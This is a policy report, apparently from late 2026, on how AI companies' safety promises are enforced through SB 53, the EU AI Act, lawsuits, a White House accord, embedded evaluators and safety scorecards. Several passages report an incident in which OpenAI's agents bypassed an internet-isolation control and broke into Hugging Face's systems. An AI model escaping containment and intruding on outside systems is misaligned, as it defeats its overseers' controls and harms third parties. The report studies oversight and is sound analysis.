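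Legislators softened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally, though they still had to give the state confidential summaries. Legislators also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so companies might not have to report a similar incident.

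Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from a company and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. Neither the White House commitments of 2023 nor any company's own framework gives an outsider these powers. Most of the leading American companies signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

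### What the penalties are worth

Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $127,000 a minute. At that rate, it would take the company eight minutes to earn enough to pay California's maximum penalty for one violation, 24 minutes for New York's $3 million penalty, and less than an hour and a half for the $10 million penalty in California's earlier draft.

The EU's maximum fine is by far the largest, at 3 per cent of annual turnover, or about 11 days' revenue. A company that earned revenue all year at the rate Anthropic did in that quarter could be fined up to roughly $2 billion. The real figure would be lower for a fast-growing company, because the Commission uses turnover from the previous financial year.

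A penalty deters a company from rushing only if it outweighs what the company gains by doing so. A few weeks' lead on a new model could easily be worth more than $1 million, so SB 53's fines are unlikely to deter a deliberate breach on their own. However, a company found to have broken a safety law could also lose customers or staff, and one that broke several rules with several models could be fined for each violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that enforcement is up to California's Attorney General, so the threat also depends on how willing one office is to bring cases.

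### The incentive to promise less

A company has a reason to write a weaker framework when breaking it is illegal, since ambitious promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. SB 53 also lets companies revise their frameworks if they publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune, "It's totally up to them to choose what the ..."

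A company can reduce the legal risk of making ambitious commitments by keeping them separate from the document the law requires. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go further than the law. Breaching the voluntary policy would therefore not automatically violate SB 53. However, the law also prohibits misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them, so statements in the voluntary policy could still violate it.

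This does not prove that Anthropic weakened anything to avoid liability. The company kept its pause commitment through the law's first eight weeks and gave other reasons for dropping it. A separate document also lets a company try out new safety practices without fear that each one will become a legal duty.

In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. If a law requires a company to follow its own framework, such an ambiguity can decide whether the company has broken the law.

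In May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised in the framework to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these tiers. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations in 2026, which could cost OpenAI $3 million if each brought the maximum penalty.

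OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so those results cannot replace the missing tier. OpenAI may have done that assessment internally. The allegation is still unusually easy to check, because anyone can compare the newer document with the reports OpenAI published about each model.

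In this case, the legal document was broader than the voluntary one. The four dangers it covers match those in the EU's Code, which suggests that European rules influenced it more than California's did. If so, a regulator can counter the incentive to promise less by specifying what a framework must cover. California's law specifies topics but leaves the standards to the company. Ziosi identifies how detailed frameworks should be as one of the state's main decisions.

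*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it in August, after the Hugging Face break-in. A company that expects to spend more on safety anyway has less to lose from a stricter law, and can gain if its rivals have to spend more too.

### Lawsuits over safety claims

Companies can also be liable for misleading the public about voluntary promises. American regulators have long treated broken privacy policies this way. In 2011, the Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook settled by accepting a binding order. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order, which is 5,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

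State attorneys general and campaigners are now trying similar arguments against AI companies. Their suits are all at an early stage.

| Who sued | Defendants | Legal theory | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight states, after Florida sued in June | OpenAI | It presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not | Filed on 14 October 2026 |
| Public Citizen and other non-profits | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division | Developing the most advanced models is an unfair business practice | Filed on 12 November 2026 |
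| California | OpenAI | It made deceptive safety claims, and its unsafe testing is a public nuisance | Filed in mid-November 2026 |

California sued OpenAI after several months of investigation. The state opened a formal inquiry into the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The department accuses the company of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state also considers OpenAI's safety claims deceptive, according to Scripps News (*California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

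The first accusation will depend partly on what OpenAI's leaders knew. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the warnings described the same weakness, they would help the state. Jakub Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI had underestimated the system would help the company, since underestimating a danger is different from knowingly accepting it.

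Public nuisance is an old legal doctrine covering conduct that harms a community's health or safety. It lets a court order a company to fix the problem, so it could change how OpenAI tests its models even if the company pays little. The deception claim could bring the state much larger penalties. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count violations by the number of people a company misled, so a false claim that reached a million users could in theory cost $2.5 billion. Courts have wide discretion and would probably award far less, but companies may still worry more about older consumer laws than about SB 53.

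Public Citizen's much more ambitious suit asks a court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. A judge may be reluctant to halt an industry under a law on business practices, particularly when legislators have chosen transparency rules instead.

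The suit also gives executives a reason to say less about danger. Securities law encourages disclosure, as it did with Anthropic's share prospectus, so an executive who publicly describes a catastrophic risk gains some protection against shareholders but also gives campaigners evidence. SB 53 reduces this problem for the largest developers by requiring them to disclose their risk assessments, so saying nothing is no longer their safest option.

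### Promises in contracts

A contract can make a promise enforceable without a new law, but usually only by those who signed it. When Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon in 2025, its limits on military use applied because the Pentagon had accepted them. The limits did not protect the company when the Pentagon demanded new terms. The people domestic surveillance would affect could not have enforced the limits, because they had no contract with either side.

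OpenAI's agreement with Delaware's attorney general on how its directors decide safety questions deals with this problem better, because the other party was a public official, who has a duty to people outside the company and does not lose a supplier by objecting. Agreements like this are rare because officials need something to bargain with. Delaware had the power to challenge OpenAI's restructuring, but most companies can change their safety policies without a state's approval.

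### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from entering other systems in unintended ways.
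2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banking and accounting use a similar design, in which each layer is there partly to catch the previous layer's failures. It also goes further than the 2023 commitments, which did not require an auditor. But *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices, and that existing controls do not always work. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet.

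The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The text allows for laws or regulations later, and Dario Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". According to Basu, Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it more like a finished job, declaring that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The administration then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to work with the companies. It had 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October.

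The companies agreed to their first deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027. The wording on boards is weaker: the companies "will aim to" have an independent committee review their compliance by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

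These dates make the accord easier to check, since the public can ask in January whether each company has named an auditor. They are much less useful for judging the quality of the audits. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire one on time and wait a year for the results, and by then it might have released several new models.

The accord could still gain some legal force indirectly. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls, a state could sue the company for deception, as it could over any other false claim.

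### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic had started on the third layer before the accord existed. On 12 September, Amodei promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Earlier outside testers usually had only a short time with a finished model. An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training, read internal discussions and talk to staff, which makes it harder for the company to show only its best evidence.

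By mid-October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) sets out the terms. The METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and can see roughly what its own risk assessment teams see. METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can remove material that it decides falls within agreed categories of sensitive information.

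METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was an early test of those terms. Although Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, METR had the right to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation. That matters here because much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

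Under this arrangement, METR publicly questioned Anthropic's view that its July models had not crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic changed its position five days later, though METR's review may not have been the cause. An evaluator that depended on the company's approval would have been less likely to publish such doubts.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners work for agencies that can demand documents and punish a bank, whereas METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. A company can withdraw an invitation when the findings become embarrassing, though doing so would attract attention.

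Money is a further problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose as another evaluator, may find that standard harder to meet than a non-profit would. Its main business includes helping companies deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in good relations with model developers. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such work and no standard for what evaluators should see. It planned to propose, by 15 December, ways for governments to support evaluators.

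The supply of qualified people is also limited, and AI companies compete for them. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined OpenAI. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said in October that evaluators need expertise and consistent methods as well as access. She pointed out that the software around a model can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator who tests only the model may miss what the complete product can do.

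### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry has a much longer record of trying to regulate itself. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a programme of principles and management codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and emergency planning. Members had to join the programme, but at first it had no outside audits and no real punishment for companies that did little.

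King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked. They followed about 3,600 American facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that companies had to report to the government. After adjusting for each facility's size and industry, they found that members improved no faster than non-members, and some of the results suggested that members improved more slowly.

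The comparison is limited because companies were not assigned to the programme at random. Members tended to pollute more than others in their industry to begin with, and they may have differed in ways the data did not capture. King and Lenox's explanation is that a programme without sanctions attracts companies that want its good reputation but do not intend to change. The public cannot easily tell these companies from sincere members, who therefore gain little from their extra effort.

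Later research complicated this result. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they found that it substantially reduced accidents. The difference may arise because an accident can destroy a company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. If so, AI companies' voluntary measures should work best against failures that hurt the company itself, such as theft of its models, and worst against those that mostly harm other people.

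In the 2000s, the trade association began requiring programme members to have independent auditors certify their management systems and to publish figures on their performance. King and Lenox's data end years before these changes, so their study is evidence only against the original, unaudited design.

Like the later version of Responsible Care, the White House accord requires outside auditors. But there is no equivalent for AI companies of the emissions data that made King and Lenox's study possible. A law required members and non-members alike to report those emissions. The closest equivalent in AI is the incident reporting under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which covers only the most serious events.

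## How scorecards measure whether companies keep their word

Researchers who compare AI companies have no equivalent of the chemical industry's emissions data, so most score what the companies publish about themselves. Their scorecards can cover a dozen or more companies, but a company that doesn't publish its good work may look the same as one that does none.

### Turning a promise into a score

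Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive check of how well companies had kept the 2023 White House commitments. They scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, using only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%.

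The indicator on insider threats illustrates the method. As part of protecting their model weights, the companies had promised "a robust insider threat detection program", which should catch employees who try to steal or leak a model. Wang and colleagues turned this into a score in four steps:

1. They wrote a criterion. To pass, a company had to have an insider threat programme that covered its models or AI services.
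2. They collected documents by hand, then used a script that asked Perplexity, an AI search service, what each company had done.
3. Two of the authors scored each company separately, and each gave a source and a quotation for every score.
4. If the two disagreed, all four authors discussed the case and settled on a score.

Anthropic passed because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider risk programme. Meta failed because it had said only that it intended to set one up. Google failed because it had published nothing that clearly linked such a programme to its Gemini models. Salesforce, which sells insider threat detection to other companies, failed because it did not clearly state that it used the service to protect its own AI.

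The scoring left out the word "robust", so Anthropic passed for having a programme, and nobody tested whether it would catch a thief. That is a reasonable limit for a study based on public documents, but a company can pass while doing much less than it originally promised.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people who each passed about half the items at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording. Some final scores are also hard to reconcile. Google passed the item on limiting access to model weights because it gives access only to necessary staff for business purposes. Cohere made a similar statement about its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools, but failed because it did not mention model weights.

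### Disclosure and conduct

A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found too little public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. They acknowledge this and point out that only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The study therefore measures both what companies did and how much they disclosed about it.

The problem is greatest for model weight security, where the average was only 17%. A company might have excellent security and say little about it to avoid helping attackers. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company had published enough to pass each security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk. This is a good argument for more openness, but it does not show that the companies that disclosed less had poor security.

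Even the 17% depends on how to score Palantir, a company to which the promise barely applies. Wang and colleagues did not consider it a developer of frontier models, so they gave it full marks for security by default in their detailed table, where the average is 23%. In their summary they counted it as a zero, which lowers the average to 17%.

Default passes also explain much of the highest average, 92% for watermarking and other ways of identifying AI-generated content. Eight companies received all four points because their main models did not produce audio or images. Without those 32 points and Palantir's three for security, the overall average would fall from 53% to about 50%, and Palantir's score from 47% to 30%.

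A company can also pass an indicator while acting against the spirit of its promise. Meta passed the indicator on protecting children because it worked with organisations that fight child sexual abuse, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some of that abuse. OpenAI passed for similar partnerships. The following year, Adam Raine's parents sued the company over how ChatGPT had talked to their son, a danger the indicator did not cover.

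The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behavior. All 16 companies passed the indicator on reporting what their models can do, but companies advertise their models' abilities with or without a commitment. Showing an effect would require comparing these scores with scores from before July 2023, or with those of similar companies that never signed.

### How the choice of companies changes the average

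The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that develop the most capable models. Wang and colleagues published every score, so anyone can recalculate the average for different groups.

| Companies included | Indicators passed | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 signatories | 256 of 480 | 53% |
| The six Frontier Model Forum members (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) | 134 of 180 | 74% |
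| The other ten | 122 of 300 | 41% |
| The seven that signed in July 2023 | 145 of 210 | 69% |
| The eight that signed in September 2023 | 107 of 240 | 45% |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI only | 92 of 120 | 77% |

The same table could be cited to argue that AI companies mostly keep their promises (77%) or that they mostly don't (41%). The 53% is accurate for the signatories as a group, since the study covers all of them, but it doesn't describe either the leading developers or the rest particularly well. It also leaves out companies that never signed, such as xAI and DeepSeek.

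Part of the Forum members' lead comes from how the study awards points. Membership was enough to pass two of the 30 indicators, on sharing information with other companies and on belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Without those two, the gap between the groups is still about 30 percentage points, down from 34. Forum members may be more careful or may just publish more. The commitments also suit them better, because the White House wrote the commitments mainly for companies that build powerful models. Several of the other signatories mostly use or test models that others built.

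### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead of yes-or-no questions. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. It gave seven outside experts a file of evidence on nine companies, organised into 37 indicators and six domains:

- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI more capable than people
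- governance and accountability
- information sharing

The experts include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. Each expert graded every company in each domain and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

The Future of Life Institute has published its *AI Safety Index* several times, so its scores can be compared over time. The July 2025 edition covered seven companies. The institute added Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 and Mistral in the latest edition.

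| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Safety framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | D- |
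| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | F | F |

Existential safety was the weakest domain, and the best grade in it was a D+. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Reviewers wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to reverse its February 2026 changes to its pause commitment.

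Yet Anthropic's overall score fell by only 0.01 after it dropped that commitment, and its grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ in December to a B- in July. The panel gave Anthropic credit for a comparatively detailed framework with commitments to outside audits, which may have outweighed the lost promise. Readers who saw only the grades would not know that Anthropic had withdrawn its best-known safety commitment, so the written findings are a better guide to broken or weakened promises than the overall scores.

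Outsiders cannot check how the panel reached these grades, because the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential. An average of C could come from seven experts who all gave a C or from a panel split between As and Fs. Wang and colleagues' scores are cruder, but a company can look up the evidence behind a score and contest it.

The institute also surveys companies, which helps with the disclosure problem because a company can describe practices it has not published. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, five of the nine companies completed the survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, and they received the four lowest scores, averaging 0.58 compared with 1.83 for the five that answered. Answering may have raised those five companies' scores, or companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer.

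Critics can reasonably question whether the panel is neutral. Axios noted that the Future of Life Institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. In early 2026 the institute launched its own multimillion-dollar campaign for AI safety laws. None of this makes the grades wrong, but a panel with other priorities might give less weight to existential safety and more to bias or privacy.

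Mistral objected that the index penalises companies with open-weight models. Its customers decide how to adapt its models and can add their own safety controls, so some protections may exist that Mistral does not provide. But other users can remove safeguards just as easily. Mistral also has not published a safety framework, which it could do without giving up open weights.

The panel considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so its grades predate OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, both companies' training pauses and the arrival of METR's evaluators at Anthropic. In early December, the Future of Life Institute still listed the July edition as its latest.

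### Scores for transparency, frameworks and vocabulary

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers started in 2023, has a narrower scope. It scores developers on 100 indicators of openness, covering the data and computing power behind a model, the model's abilities and risks, and how people use it. Two of Wang's co-authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also work on the index, and the White House study borrowed its method.

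The average score in the index's 2025 edition was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Some of the fall may come from changes in the questions and in which companies were scored, so it does not prove that every developer became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The index explicitly measures disclosure, so a zero is easier to interpret than in the White House study. A company that fully describes a dangerous practice can earn the same point as one that describes a safe practice.

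*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the quality of companies' written policies. It scores 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found in the 12 frameworks for each criterion would still score only 52%. These scores look much worse than the AI Safety Index's grades for safety frameworks, mainly because the criteria are so demanding. Because the scores cover only what the documents promise, a company could score well and then ignore its own framework.

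In *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, a George Washington University study, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They read the companies' websites, counted terms such as "fair", "safety" and "human rights" in three of the companies' technical reports, and asked the chatbots how their developers had trained them.

The researchers found 391 relevant words out of 97,854, which is 0.4%. The paper gives the figure as .004%, a hundred times too low, and George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) repeats the mistake. The correct figure is still hard to interpret, because nobody knows what percentage a responsible company would reach, and a company could double its count by adding a page of text without changing its practices.

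The word list causes further problems. "Safety" and its variants account for 184 of the 391 matches. "Open" accounts for another 53, including more than half of DeepSeek's total of 65, though a technical report may use the word just to describe open-source software. The count for "responsible" also includes "responsiveness", which may have nothing to do with ethics.

The chatbots' answers are also weak evidence, because a chatbot can produce a plausible account of its training without having reliable information about it. Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge that some people will doubt this method, but believe the answers still reflect the developers' priorities.

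Moreno and Aaronson's most useful finding is that none of the four companies they studied named on its website the staff, managers or directors accountable for responsible AI. Anyone can check this, and a company could fix it quickly. The published version of their study, *Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?* (2025), reports significant gaps between rhetoric and practice. But the study mostly compares some of the companies' statements with others, so it is better evidence of inconsistent communication than of conduct. Moreno and Aaronson also caution that the four companies may not be representative.

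### Why the rankings disagree

| Scorecard | What it measures | Who decides the scores | Date of evidence | Highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments | The study's authors, using 30 yes-or-no indicators | To the end of 2024 | OpenAI 83%, Apple 13% |
| AI Safety Index | Safety practices in general | Seven experts, who choose their own weights | To June 2026 | Anthropic C+, Mistral F |
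| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Openness about models and their use | The index's authors, using 100 indicators | 2025 edition | IBM 95, xAI and Midjourney 14 |
| Framework scoring | Quality of written safety frameworks | The study's authors, using 65 criteria | 2025 | 35% to 8% |
| Aaronson and Moreno | Statements about responsible AI | The study's authors, who do not give overall scores | 2025 | No ranking |

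A company's score depends most on what the researchers choose to measure. IBM ranked first for transparency but passed only 53% of the White House indicators. It had described its models thoroughly, but Wang and colleagues found no bug bounty for its AI and no clear evidence of how it protected its model weights. Both results can be right because a company can be very open about some things and say little about others.

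The weights given to indicators matter most when companies' scores are close. OpenAI beat Anthropic in the White House study by one indicator, 25 to 24. Anthropic lost three points on the last commitment, which covers AI for problems such as cancer and climate change, AI education, and public understanding of the technology. Without that commitment, Anthropic would come first with 89% and OpenAI second with 85%. Which company kept its word better therefore depends on whether training courses and medical partnerships should count as much as safety tests.

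Wang and colleagues gave each indicator the same weight, so a commitment with seven indicators counted more than three times as much as one with two. If each of the eight commitments counted equally, the overall average would be 49%, and Microsoft would overtake Google.

The date of the evidence matters because companies change quickly. xAI's score in the AI Safety Index almost halved between December 2025 and July 2026, and DeepSeek's fell by more than half. Wang and colleagues' evidence is almost two years old and predates Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards and all the frameworks that companies published to meet the Seoul deadline in early 2025.

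The rankings agree more than the table suggests, however. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta appear in both the White House study and the AI Safety Index. In both, Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places, Google comes third and Meta fourth, even though the researchers used different methods and evidence from about 18 months apart. But both scorecards reward disclosure, so the order may partly reflect how much each company publishes.

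### Whether companies respond to their scores

The best evidence that companies respond to scorecards comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In October 2023, the index scored ten developers using public information, and the average was 37 out of 100. For the May 2024 edition, researchers asked developers to submit reports, and the average for 14 developers rose to 58. On average, each developer disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators. The scoring process led companies to publish more, at least while researchers were asking for reports. The lower average in 2025 suggests that the improvement may not have lasted, although the questions had changed.

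The AI Safety Index provides weaker evidence. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the index was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. He said more than half of them now answer the survey, whereas at first there was little or no interest. Tegmark has an obvious interest in this being true, and a company can answer a survey without changing how it tests a model.

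Between July 2025 and July 2026, Google DeepMind's and Meta's scores each rose by about a quarter of a point, OpenAI's rose slightly less, Anthropic's stayed level and xAI's fell by more than half a point. Meta's gain came partly from a more detailed safety framework. But the institute notes that several companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, so the threat of fines is at least as plausible a reason for the changes as a D grade.

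Scorecards may work better when other people use them to press companies. For a 2024 study of an older index that ranks technology companies on users' rights, Lauren Kogen interviewed representatives of companies and civil society groups. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the study, the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use to push for change. Anthropic's staff or customers could use the AI Safety Index similarly, for example to ask why the company has not followed the advice on its pause commitment.

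A company that wants a better score will usually start with the easiest improvements. Google could probably pass the insider threat indicator by publishing a paragraph about a programme it already has. The public would learn something useful, but Google's models would be no safer from theft. To detect a change in conduct, researchers would need to know when a practice began and whether the company had already planned it, but companies rarely disclose either.

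Higher disclosure scores will also become harder to interpret as laws take effect. A company that publishes a safety framework now may be responding to a scorecard or obeying California's SB 53.

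## How comparative case studies choose companies

Scorecards cover many companies but mostly measure what each one publishes. A comparative case study covers only a few, so the researcher has time to examine each in depth and try to explain its conduct. But with so few companies, the choice of which to study can determine the result.

Frimpong's study of ethics suppression at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft states its selection criteria clearly enough for readers to work out how they affect the findings.

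### Four companies and one researcher

To enter the study, a company needed:

1. a significant role in developing advanced AI;
2. a public responsible AI or AI ethics framework;
3. documented controversies over governance, internal dissent, or ethical disputes about deploying AI;
4. substantial exposure to competitive pressure.

Frimpong then read public documents about each company, including policies, executives' statements, news investigations and academic papers. Working alone, Frimpong sorted the evidence under five headings: the company's formal ethics structures, their authority over decisions, competitive pressure, staff's ability to escalate concerns, and whether oversight kept its influence.

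The table gives the main finding for each company and the sources behind it.

| Company | Main finding | Sources include |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Google spread oversight across many units, which made it visible but diluted its authority | Articles on Timnit Gebru and the dispute over her paper, and a 2019 article on an AI ethics board that Google closed |
| OpenAI | Pressure to commercialise left less room for caution, delay or dissent | News reports on the 2023 leadership crisis, departures of safety researchers, and the closure of a safety-related team in 2026 |
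| Meta | Oversight often reacted to problems after release instead of intervening during development | Meta's own responsible AI page and a 2018 book on content moderation |
| Microsoft | A mature governance system was still exposed to pressure to deploy quickly | Microsoft's own principles page and a 2021 paper on the risks of language models |

The evidence is strongest for OpenAI because several news reports describe disputes over safety and changes to the teams responsible for it. It is much weaker for Meta. The book on content moderation came out years before Meta released its first Llama model, so it doesn't cover how the company oversaw that release.

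Some of the Google evidence also fits the theory poorly. Frimpong cites the 2019 article to support a claim that Google cut its ethics functions as competition intensified. But according to the article's headline, Google scrapped the board "in the wake of employee protest", and this happened more than three years before ChatGPT's release.

### Findings that follow from the criteria

The selection criteria guarantee some of the paper's results. Frimpong reports that all four companies had visible ethics structures, but a company without a public framework was not eligible for the study. The criteria also guarantee the finding that all four were under pressure to move quickly.

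Moreno and Aaronson studied a different set of companies and got a different result. Of their four companies, OpenAI and Google mentioned responsible AI or something similar on their websites, but xAI and DeepSeek did not, according to George Washington University. Although checking websites is a narrower test than Frimpong's, their study read alone would suggest that half the industry had no public ethics commitments, while Frimpong's would suggest that such commitments were universal.

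Requiring documented controversy causes a more serious problem called selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because they already show the result the study sets out to explain. Staff often go public because they have failed to change a decision internally, so a search for controversies will tend to find companies where oversight failed. Controversy does not always indicate weak oversight, though, since the protests over Project Maven ended with Google giving up a contract.

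Choosing companies by their public disputes will also miss companies at both extremes. There may be no public dispute at a company whose ethics staff resolve problems quietly, or at one that has frightened its staff into silence, even though the second would be a severe case of ethics suppression.

To learn whether competitive pressure weakens oversight, a researcher has to compare companies under more pressure with companies under less, or compare the same company at times when it was under different amounts of pressure. A study that includes only companies under strong pressure can't make the first comparison. Frimpong describes changes at the four companies but does not measure how much pressure each was under before and after those changes.

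### A warning from development economics

Political scientists have long known about this problem. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) illustrates it with research on why some developing countries grew much faster than others.

Researchers often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, whose economies had all grown quickly. Governments in all five had also repressed or co-opted organised labour, and many researchers concluded that this had helped growth.

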